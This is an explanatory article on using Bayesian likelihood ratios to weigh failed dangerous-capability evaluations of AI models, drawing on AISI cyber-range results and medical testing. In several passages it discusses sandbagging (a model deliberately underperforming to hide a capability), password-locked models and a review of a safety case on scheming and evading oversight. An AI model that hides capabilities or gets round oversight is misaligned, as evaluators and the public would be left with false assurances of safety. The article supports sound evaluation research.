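# Bayesian likelihood ratios for failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability

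## What is a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Testers give the model a task, some tools and a budget, try to get its best performance, and record how far it gets. If the model does not complete the task, the attempt to elicit, or draw out, the capability has failed, and testers have a negative result. A negative result is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but never proof, and that evidence can be strong or very weak depending on the test. Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising beliefs in light of evidence, can help work out how much a particular failure should count.

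The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests new models from the leading developers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports how Anthropic's model did on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The model never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", which AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, describes as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

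The model may have been unable to carry out such an attack, or it may have had the ability and the test did not bring it out. AISI warned against assuming the model was unable. The model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections of the range, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Each attempt also stopped at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving with the budget at that point.

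AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version may have had the ability too, in which case its failure was a false negative. But the newer checkpoint was stronger in general (it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts), so the April version may instead have lacked the ability.

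### Who runs the tests, and what rests on them

Developers test their own models, as do outside groups such as AISI, the non-profit METR, and the private firm Irregular. METR evaluates how well frontier models act autonomously, sometimes in partnership with the developer, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a recent negative result, in which OpenAI's model succeeded on none of the "Elite" challenges in a suite built on real software and hardware, though it succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" ones.

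What a failed attempt shows depends on the kind of assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common kinds. The cheapest compares a new model with a released model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is safe too. A more direct method tests whether the model can supply a bottleneck skill, one that experts think the harm requires, such as laboratory technique for a novice who wants a biological weapon. The most expensive simulates the threat by having novices attempt the core steps of an attack with and without the model. A negative result then means that access to the model did not noticeably raise the novices' success rate.

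Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use these results in their published safety frameworks. Each framework names capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and the developer tests for them. If the tests do not find the capability, the developer can usually proceed without the extra safeguards. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of danger, describes an early case in *The Evals Gap* (2024). OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" for weapons-related knowledge and for persuasion, and could release it because its rules allowed the release of any model rated "medium" or below. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer can face months of delay while it strengthens its security. The developer therefore has a financial interest in a negative result, while the public bears much of the risk if that result is wrong.

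### Elicitation

A model fresh from training does not come with a list of what it can do. Elicitation is the work of getting it to show its best performance, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- many candidate answers, from which the tester picks the best
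- an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop so that it can act, look at the outcome and try again
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work

AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task in question. They can show it demonstrations to imitate, or let it try repeatedly and reward the good attempts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that even thorough fine-tuning does not reveal what the model would gain from tools or a scaffold.

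How much elicitation is enough depends on whose skill the testers need to match. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as an attempt to find an upper bound, so the testers should do at least as well as anyone who will get hold of the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably better at elicitation than the lone-wolf terrorists it represents, but it is not better than the whole open-source community, which will keep improving its methods for years after the test. Redwood Research separates this from the concern that something in the model's ordinary use will trigger behaviour that the test did not, for instance because the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its real ability).

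Testers also hardly ever run the real harmful task. They build a proxy for it, elicit the model's best performance on that, and extrapolate. Sometimes the proxy is easier than the real task, which makes a failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. For example, AISI's two ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a model that cannot beat an undefended network is unlikely to beat the same network when it is defended.

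### Having a capability and showing it

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot contain a French–English dictionary.

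Models sometimes have capabilities they do not show. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although the models could give better ones. To study such cases, the same researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password sees the weaker performance. The researchers call a capability hidden when some prompt elicits it but the tester does not know which one.

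Under this definition, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. A single successful prompt shows that the model has the capability, but to show that it doesn't, every reasonable prompt would have to fail, and nobody can try them all.

The definition has two weaknesses that matter for dangerous capabilities. First, it excludes capabilities that a little fine-tuning would reveal. That is acceptable for a model that users can reach only through the developer's servers, but it makes the definition much too narrow for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Second, "reasonable" is vague. For example, it is unclear whether telling the model which part of a network to attack first is reasonable, since a professional intruder would know this and a teenager might not.

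### From "cannot" to a capability hypothesis

The claim "the model cannot do X" is too vague to assign a probability to, because it doesn't specify what would make it true. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a statement about a model's capabilities describes only one testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them. They audited the research literature on language models and estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. They give the invented but typical example of a paper announcing that language models fail at clinical diagnosis after testing only GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search.

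Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about rates of harmful output. The rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

The remedy is to replace "can do X" with a capability hypothesis, a claim that specifies the model, the task, the minimum success rate, the kind of user, and the tools, effort and spending allowed. AISI words some of its findings almost this way. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite.

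These details can change whether a result counts as a failure. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which clearly meets the threshold if the hypothesis requires one success in ten, but most likely doesn't if it requires 80%. An attacker who can easily retry will care about the lower threshold. The token budget matters too. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap.

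Now take the vague claim that Mythos Preview cannot attack industrial control systems. The capability it denies could be any of these:

1. The April 2026 checkpoint, working alone in AISI's set-up with 100 million tokens per attempt, completes Cooling Tower from start to finish in at least one attempt in ten.
2. The same checkpoint, with the same set-up and budget, starts inside the industrial part of Cooling Tower, with the access an attacker would have won by then, and completes the rest in at least one attempt in ten.
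3. Three professional penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their networks) use the same checkpoint with a billion tokens per attempt, step in whenever it gets stuck, and complete Cooling Tower in at least one attempt in ten.

AISI's April result bears directly on the claim about the model working alone. It hardly touches the claim about the industrial part, since the model got stuck elsewhere. It counts for something against the assisted team, though not much, because three professionals might well have pushed the model past the place where it stopped. (One would also want to know how the three get on *without* the model, for the same reason that Greenblatt and colleagues disallow the dictionary.)

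Some of these claims also imply others, which constrains their probabilities. A model that can complete the whole range alone can also complete the last part of it, and a team of professionals using the model could complete the range by letting it run. So anyone who gives the solo claim a probability of 20% has to give each of the others at least 20%. If one expert puts the chance that "the model can do it" at 5% and another puts it at 60%, they may simply have different claims in mind.

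### Prior, posterior, odds and sensitivity

The *prior* is the probability a tester gives the capability hypothesis before taking the result into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. It is often easier to work with *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial, because a test result changes them by a single multiplication. If a tester's prior for the solo claim is 20%, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. If the failure brings the tester down to a posterior of 5%, the odds fall to 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19.

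How much a failed attempt lowers the odds that a model has the capability depends mainly on the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that the test shows the capability if the model has it. If 100 models with the capability took a test with 90% sensitivity, it would detect the capability in about 90 of them. At 20% sensitivity, it would miss about 80, so a failure is likely whether or not a model has the capability. Sensitivity also depends on which capability is in question. AISI's April run may have been quite sensitive to the ability to complete Cooling Tower alone, but it was surely much less sensitive to skill with industrial equipment.

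Evaluators have mostly described the difficulty without numbers. Apollo Research names elicitation as one cause of the "evals gap", the shortfall between the tests that serious safety claims would require and the tests that exist. It notes in a footnote that absence of evidence is *some* evidence of absence, though not conclusive, which is more accurate than its slogan that "absence of evidence is not (strict) evidence of absence". Apollo Research adds that the field has no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried", which in the terms used here means that the sensitivity is unknown. It compares the problem to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions. Developers looked for jailbreaks before release, but for almost every release at the time, users found one within hours or days.

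*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, also says that no test now available is good enough to establish that a model lacks a particular harmful capability. Its example is a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. If ruling out a capability means bringing its probability to zero, no test with a sensitivity below 100% can do it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs only a posterior probability low enough for that decision, but cannot calculate one without some estimate of how often the test would detect the capability in a model that has it.

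## How much should one failure lower the probability that the model is capable?

A tester who lowers the probability of the solo claim about Cooling Tower from 20% to 5% multiplies its odds by about 0.21. Under Bayes' rule, one failure justifies that factor only if a capable model was about 0.21 times as likely to fail the test as an incapable one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 can carry out a certain attack. All 1,000 take a test that has a sensitivity of 50% and that no incapable model passes, so 150 capable models and all 700 incapable models fail. Of these 850 failures, 150 (17.6%) come from capable models, so a tester with a prior of 30% should lower it to 17.6% after one failure. If the sensitivity were 95%, only 15 capable models would fail, out of 715 failures in all, and the posterior would be 2.1%.

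### The rule in odds form

Let p be the prior, s the sensitivity and a the false-positive rate. A failure can come about in two ways. The model can be capable and fail anyway, which has probability p × (1 − s). Or it can be incapable and fail as it should, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − a). The posterior odds are the first of these probabilities divided by the second:

posterior odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − s) / (1 − a)]

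The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio of a failure, which is the probability that a capable model fails divided by the probability that an incapable one does. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. With p = 0.3, s = 0.5 and a = 0, the prior odds are 0.429, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the posterior odds are 0.214. Dividing 0.214 by 1.214 gives 17.6% again.

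If incapable models never pass, a is zero and the posterior probability simplifies to p(1 − s) / (1 − ps), where the denominator is the overall probability of a failure. That assumption is a reasonable first approximation for a long simulated attack, since a model without the skill is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. The table gives the posterior after one failure under this assumption.

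| Prior | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.95 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

When sensitivity (s) is high, small differences in it matter a great deal. If the test has no false positives, the likelihood ratio for a failed attempt is 1 − s, the share of capable models that the test misses. Raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts that share from 5% to 1%, a factor of five. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts it from 80% to 20%, a factor of only four. The tester who went from 20% to 5% was implicitly assuming a sensitivity of about 0.79.

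### The sensitivity needed to reach a target

A developer may start from the other end, with a posterior that would be low enough, and ask how good the test has to be. Call the target q. With no false positives, the formula turns round to:

s = 1 − [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

For one failure to lower the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 1%, the odds must fall from 1 to 1/99. The test can then miss at most about one capable model in 99, so s must be at least about 0.99. Going from 10% to 1% requires the odds to fall by a factor of eleven, from 1/9 to 1/99, so an s of about 0.91 is enough. Going from 80% to 1% requires an s above 0.997.

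Those numbers are hard to reach, because s has to account for everything that could make a capable model fail, including mistakes by the testers. If there is a 5% chance that a configuration error made the task impossible, s cannot be higher than 0.95, however thorough the elicitation was, and a failure cannot lower a 50% prior below 4.8%. Repeating the test with the same error would not lower that limit.

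### Diagnostic testing in medicine

Doctors have an established way to handle the same problem when a patient tests negative. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, give the odds-form rule with the probabilities of disease before and after the test as the prior and posterior. They say that a likelihood ratio below 0.1 is, in most circumstances, strong evidence for ruling out a disease. For a test without false positives, that means a sensitivity above 0.9. Such evidence can still leave a lot of doubt, since a ratio of 0.1 lowers a 50% prior to 9% but an 80% prior only to 29%.

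Suppose a swab test detects 70% of covid-19 infections and never gives a false alarm. A patient with symptoms and a recent exposure might have a 50% chance of infection before the test. A negative result lowers that to 23%, which is still too high for a visit to an elderly relative. If the patient wants the chance to be below 5% before visiting, a negative result is enough only if the chance was below about 15% before the test.

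Deeks and Altman recommend likelihood ratios partly because they can be used with different priors. The share of patients who test negative and turn out to be healthy depends on how common the disease was in the group studied, so a doctor can rarely apply that figure to other patients. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem. Similarly, an expert who gives a model a 5% chance of being capable and another who gives it 80% can agree that a failure divides the odds by five, and each can apply that factor to their own prior.

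A worked example from medicine treats heavy smoking as a test for obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years, compared with 1.4% of 144 people without it. For someone with a prior probability of 10%, having smoked that much raises the probability of disease to 69%. Not having smoked that much has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 and lowers the probability only to 7.5%, because most people with the disease had not smoked that much either.

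Deeks and Altman split the same smokers into finer groups, each with its own likelihood ratio, and warn that forcing results into two categories may discard useful information. A model that stops at step 3 of a 32-step attack and one that stops at step 30 have both failed, but a capable model is far more likely than an incapable one to stop at step 30. A tester who records how far the model got can use a separate likelihood ratio for each stopping point. The ratio for a near miss could even be above 1, in which case the failure would raise the probability that the model is capable.

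### Why a success usually counts for more

A success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by s / a. If the sensitivity s is 0.8 and the false-positive rate a is 0.01, a success multiplies the odds by 80 and a failure divides them by about 5. A tester who starts at 50% goes to 98.8% after a success and to 16.8% after a failure.

This asymmetry is common but not universal. As long as s is larger than a, a success changes the odds by a larger factor than a failure does exactly when a is smaller than 1 − s, that is, when the test passes incapable models less often than it fails capable ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) reach the same condition for someone who starts at even odds in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, and add that many clinical and psychological tests meet it. Dangerous-capability tests probably meet it too, since a capable model has many ways to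 fail and an incapable one has few ways to succeed. But if a test has a sensitivity of 0.99 and careless scoring that passes 10% of incapable models, the asymmetry reverses, because a success multiplies the odds by about 10 and a failure divides them by 90.

Kaur describes the extreme case, in which the question is whether a model can produce a harmful output under any elicitation procedure at all. If testers reproduce the output with a procedure whose false-positive rate is a, the likelihood ratio is 1/a, which can be very large. If they never see it, Kaur puts the ratio at about 1 however many times they try, because an output that is rare enough will probably stay out of sight even in a model that can produce it. That holds only while the output is so rare that the whole series of attempts would probably miss it. (A later section works out how the number of attempts matters.)

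The asymmetry also shrinks when the question is how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur compares a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.05%. In 520 trials, seeing no harmful outputs multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and seeing exactly one multiplies them by 1.54, so neither result would be strong evidence.

### False positives

An incapable model can appear to succeed if the answers were in its training data, or if it exploits a bug in the scoring instead of doing the task. Such false positives make successes less convincing. They also make failures less convincing, because incapable models don't always fail.

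The damage is very unequal, though. Take a sensitivity of 0.8 and a prior of 50%:

| False-positive rate | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

A false-positive rate, a, of 10% makes a success much weaker evidence of capability but barely changes how much a failure counts against it. Testers can also investigate a suspicious success by reading the record of what the model did, fixing the bug and running the task again. So for negative results it is usually safe to ignore a and focus on s.

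In the last row, s equals a, so capable and incapable models pass equally often. The likelihood ratio is 1, and neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about the capability. High sensitivity alone is therefore not enough to make a failure informative. Medical students learn the mnemonic "SnNOut", meaning that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the disease out. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives the fuller formula, which also includes how the test behaves in healthy people. A test that flags 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy is very sensitive, but its results don't help distinguish the two groups.

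### Checking that the numbers are consistent

Before the test, a tester can work out the posterior for each possible result. Weighted by the chance of each result, these posteriors must average to the prior. For example, if the prior is 30%, the sensitivity is 50% and there are no false positives, the test has a 15% chance of success and an 85% chance of failure. A success would raise the probability that the model is capable to 100%, and a failure would lower it to 17.6%. The weighted average is 15% + 15% = 30%. With the same prior, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, there is a 31% chance that the posterior will be 77.4% and a 69% chance that it will be 8.7%, which again averages to 30%.

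In a passage quoted on Econlib, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that the prior always lies between the posterior after a success and the posterior after a failure. So if a success would raise the probability that the model has a capability, a failure must lower it, at least slightly.

The check also applies to developers who are too reassured by a failure. Suppose a developer says that a failure lowered its probability from 30% to 3%. For the possible results to average to 30%, the developer must have given success about a 28% chance before the test. If a success would have astonished everyone on the team, either the prior was much lower than 30% or the test was much less sensitive than the developer now assumes.

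### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Philosophers and statisticians have argued for decades over the saying that Apollo Research qualified in its footnote. The American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it in 2002, when United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying, taken literally, is usually false. If inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings in a country with such weapons than in one without them, then searching and finding nothing is evidence that the weapons were not there.

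Stephens's conditions are that the person isn't already certain, takes everything known into account, and looks for something more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, the last condition means that s is greater than a. His example is a cabin in the snow. Seeing no bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, clean snow is just as likely with a bear as without one. A sandbagging model would be like a bear that covers its own tracks, because it has the capability and hides it. If nobody looks outside, nobody sees tracks whether or not a bear has visited, and in the same way an evaluation that no one ran provides no evidence.

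Stephens also gives reasons why people keep repeating the saying. One is that it is true as a point of logic, since nobody can *deduce* that something doesn't exist from a failure to find it. Another is that it warns against a common mistake in reading clinical trials, which Altman and Bland (1995) criticize in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Researchers often call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, and readers take this to mean that there is no difference. Many trials are too small to support that conclusion. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 "negative" trials, only 30% of which were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

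Their worst example was a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had 100. If a worthwhile difference existed, the trial had a 5% chance of finding it. If there was no difference, it still had a 5% chance of a significant result, by the usual convention. So s and a were equal, and the likelihood ratio of the "negative" result was 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. A reader who knew only that the result was not significant therefore had no evidence against a worthwhile difference, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

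The mistake can do harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) after heart attacks found a significant benefit, and doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value. Together, the trials showed that it cut deaths by 22%. If the drugs had done nothing, about one trial in 24 should have reached significance by chance, so even five significant results suggested that they worked.

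Some searches fall between these cases and are only slightly better than useless. In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihood ratios to examine what fossils, found or missing, imply about common ancestry. Suppose that if two species share an ancestor, palaeontologists have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of some intermediate form. Not finding one then has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.99, which is negligible evidence against common ancestry, while finding one could be strong evidence for it. A quick test of a model with a weak prompt and a small budget may be more like this fossil search than like a good medical test.

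Logic textbooks describe a related fallacy, the argument from ignorance, which goes back to John Locke. The standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) calls such arguments "not unsound but simply weak". *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) attributes the weakness of the ghost argument to the low sensitivity of any test for ghosts and the low prior that ghosts exist. Other arguments of the same form are fine. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because the timetable would have listed it.

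People seem to reason roughly this way without being taught to. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues in which someone argued for or against a claim, such as that privatising public transport is beneficial, and asked how convinced the listener should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings averaged 4.53 for arguments that the claim was true and 4.27 for arguments that it was false. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones. It is fair to read a negative evaluation the same way, giving the quality of the test much more weight than the fact that the result was negative.

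The odds formula requires only that s be greater than a, so even a search with a 5% chance of success can provide a little evidence when it fails. Brewer's objection to the probabilistic account, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, therefore doesn't work against the formula. Brewer takes the account to say that absence counts as evidence only when finding something was highly expected, and objects that scientists who study the distant past use absences all the time, though they rarely expect to find anything in particular. Brewer proposes that they are right to do so because an absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, and a weak negative result is indeed useful for that. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, the useful response was to ask what had stopped it there and whether it would do better if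 it started further in.

### Should testers put numbers on it?

Evaluators may reason in terms of likelihood ratios without publishing numbers for them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. But they published no point estimates in the main text because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

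A second failure is weaker evidence if it has the same cause as the first. Suppose a model with a 50% prior probability of being capable fails two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.8. If a capable model's chances of failing them are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 0.04 and the posterior is 3.8%. If a capable model that fails the first test always fails the second for the same reason, the second failure adds no evidence and the posterior stays at 16.7%.

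As with Cooling Tower, whether the tests measure the right thing depends on the claim. The reviewers found that the evidence on stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, moderately supported one claim of inability but only weakly supported the stronger claim that the model lacked the stealth of top human experts in real use. The same set of failures can therefore need a different likelihood ratio for each claim.

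Subjective probabilities are the easiest of these problems to handle, because testers can use a range. If the prior is 30% and testers can only place the sensitivity between 0.5 and 0.8, the posterior after one failure is between 7.9% and 17.6%. Even the lowest value in that range is too high for a developer that needs the probability to be below 5%.

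## Why can a capable model fail the test?

Testers who can place the sensitivity only between 0.5 and 0.8 can often narrow that range by listing what has to go right for a capable model to pass. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives such a list for developers who want to argue that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. In its example, the developer claims that the model cannot bring a non-expert up to the level of an apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure, and cites a poor score on a set of hacking exercises as evidence. To get from the score to the claim, the developer has to defend the assumptions that the exercises predict skill at the real work, that the pass mark is in the right place, that nobody made a serious error in running the test, that the testers tried hard enough, and that the model did not underperform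 on purpose.

Goemans and colleagues treat each step as true or false, but they suggest that developers could give each step a probability and use these to calculate the probability of the conclusion. For a negative result, that amounts to breaking the sensitivity into factors.

### Sensitivity as a product

A capable model passes the test if six conditions all hold. In this invented example, each number is the probability that its condition holds for a capable model, given that all the conditions above it hold.

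| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The task represents the capability | 0.90 |
| The test environment works | 0.95 |
| The elicitation method is good enough | 0.85 |
| The budget is large enough | 0.85 |
| The model tries | 0.90 |
| The grader recognises a success | 0.95 |

The sensitivity is the product:

s = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.53

None of the six numbers looks alarming, yet the test misses almost half of all capable models. A failed elicitation attempt therefore lowers a 30% prior that the model is capable to only about 17%. A tester who skimmed the column and assumed the test was about 90% sensitive would have lowered it to 4%.

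If all six factors were equal, each would have to be above 0.99 for s to reach 0.95. Because s is the product of the factors, it can't be larger than the smallest one, so testers gain most by working on the weakest condition. Making the environment fully reliable would raise s from 0.53 to 0.56, while guaranteeing a sufficient budget would raise it to 0.62.

The factors have to be conditional probabilities, because errors often have a common cause. Suppose one test in ten is careless and gets both the environment and the grading wrong, while the other nine get both right. Multiplying the separate 90% probabilities gives 81%, but both conditions hold in 90% of tests, because the grading is always right when the environment works. In such a case, testers who estimate each factor separately and multiply will underestimate the sensitivity.

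The product does not account for chance. A model that succeeds in one of ten attempts will probably fail a single attempt even when all six conditions hold, so the example assumes enough attempts that the model is unlikely to fail them all by chance.

The requirements for each condition depend on the capability hypothesis. A budget of 100 million tokens per attempt is large enough if the hypothesis is limited to that budget, but may be far too small if the hypothesis concerns a criminal group that can spend ten times as much.

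### Tasks and environments

Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. The model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These challenges are easy to grade and cover many skills. But a model that could be useful to a real intruder might still fail because a challenge depends on an obscure trick or because, as on Cooling Tower, the model gets stuck before it reaches the part that matters.

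A model that gives a novice real help will still fail if the pass mark is too high. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well people of different skill levels do on the same challenges without the model. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, though they note that volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers.

They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Even if the test seems well designed, a developer who tries several sets of tasks and reports only the one that the model failed makes a reported failure likely whether or not the model is capable, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

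Even a well-chosen task is uninformative if the software around it is broken. Anthropic found four incidents, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet during what was supposed to be an offline simulation. The extra access wouldn't have caused a false negative. But a crashed server or a missing password can make a task impossible, and such problems are easier to overlook because the run looks like an ordinary failure.

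Another model's success at a task is evidence that the task can be solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, but two newer models solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range was therefore solvable, at least as AISI had configured it for those runs.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence if the set-up may be unable to reveal the capability at all. Let w be the probability that it is unable to, and suppose that otherwise a capable model succeeds on each attempt with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that a capable model fails all n attempts is then w + (1 − w)(1 − q)ⁿ. With w = 0.2, q = 0.3 and n = 10, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or 0.22, compared with 0.028 if the set-up were certain to work. Going from ten attempts to a hundred lowers the 0.22 only to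 0.20, because the probability cannot fall below w. A tester who has already made ten attempts would therefore do better to spend the money on checking the set-up.

### The token budget

Models use tokens to reason, run commands, read the output, and recover from mistakes. Testers cap the total to control costs and make models comparable. AISI, for example, keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks cyber skills over time, but acknowledges that this understates what models can do. A fixed cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but a failure under it is weak evidence of inability.

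Until late 2025, capping tokens or turns usually had little effect on test results. Older models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly prolonged their failures. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), which describes joint work with Irregular, found that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. AISI ran some of its private tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and Irregular ran some of its own with a limit of 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so with a cap of 10 million, AISI would have recorded those tasks as failures.

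An attacker could easily afford such budgets. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive run cost less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each.

The effect was larger on the long simulated attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau. The person running the model needs no technical skill to get this gain.

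On AISI's cyber tasks, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the capability hypothesis requires a success rate of at least 20% with 50 million tokens, this model has the capability, but a test capped at 2 million would probably miss it.

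#### How far the effect extends

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger budgets help outside cybersecurity. It ran three successive models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also reused AISI's data on a partly different set of models from its capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

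The test used the same simple method for every model. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software stopped it after three equivalent answers in a row. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition.

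The table compares the largest budget that testers typically allow with the largest in the study. The gains are averages across the six models. "Flat" means the score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | At the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
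| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | The two oldest models flat, most newer ones rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Most models flat |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | All six flat |
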